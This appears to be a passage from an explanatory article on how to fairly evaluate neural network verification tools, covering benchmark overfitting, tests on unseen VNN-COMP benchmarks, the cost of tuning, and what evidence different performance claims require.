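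### Running once on an unseen benchmark

The strongest test uses a benchmark that the developers have never run. They freeze the code and all settings, and someone else chooses the networks and properties. The tool then runs once, and the paper reports every result, including crashes and unsupported layers. If the developers change the tool after seeing the results, they need another unseen benchmark for the next test.

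Later editions of VNN-COMP can supply such benchmarks. A researcher could run the tools submitted in 2025 on the benchmarks added in 2026, if the files exist in a format that the old tools can read. NeuralSAT may have been tested this way unintentionally, since the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. If the reports are correct, its results on certified training, a benchmark added in 2026, come from code finished before the benchmark was published. Its fourth place overall is weaker evidence, because its developers already knew most of the benchmarks.

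A tool may solve far fewer instances on an unseen benchmark because it was overfitted to the old one or because the new problems are harder. Distinguishing these causes requires running the older tools on the new benchmark too. If every tool solves 30% fewer instances, the new problems are probably harder. A drop that affects only the new tool suggests that its method or settings do not transfer, although the new benchmark may contain a type of problem the method was never intended for.

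Developers had the opportunity to fit their tools to the benchmarks, and in some cases they chose settings for each one, but this does not show that the leading tools of 2026 are overfitted. The competition tables do not compare default settings with tuned ones or include runs on retrained copies of the networks. It is unknown how much of any tool's lead would disappear outside these benchmarks.

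### When specialising is the aim

Tuning a verifier to a few networks is reasonable if those are the only networks that matter. A manufacturer that must verify one fixed controller does not need the tool to work well on image classifiers. The time spent tuning should still count. If a search tries 250 combinations at one minute each and the best one saves 30 seconds per run, it takes 500 runs to make up the time spent searching.

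Researchers can also study specialised algorithms for their own sake. James Ferlez proposed TLLVerifyBench so that researchers could compare general verifiers with algorithms designed for two-level lattice networks. Success on that benchmark supports a claim about lattice networks, and an author who claims only that much need not test on anything else.

The tests that a paper needs depend on how far its claim reaches.

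| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The tool is fastest on these networks | the results themselves, with the time spent on tuning |
| The tool will still work each time a company retrains its network | retrained networks with the same settings |
| A new splitting rule is better than existing ones | equal tuning for all rules, rewritten and retrained networks, and an unseen benchmark |
| Non-experts can use the tool successfully | default settings on an unseen benchmark |

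With a constant supply of new benchmarks, nobody could tell whether tools were improving from year to year. JuliaReach's faster times in 2026 were meaningful only because ARCH-COMP had kept the same tasks and server. The VNN-COMP organisers are considering scored benchmarks designed to track such progress. If these stay fixed for several years, developers will learn what works on them. Running the tools each year on both the public set and a secret set of networks of the same kind would show whether the progress extends beyond the public set.
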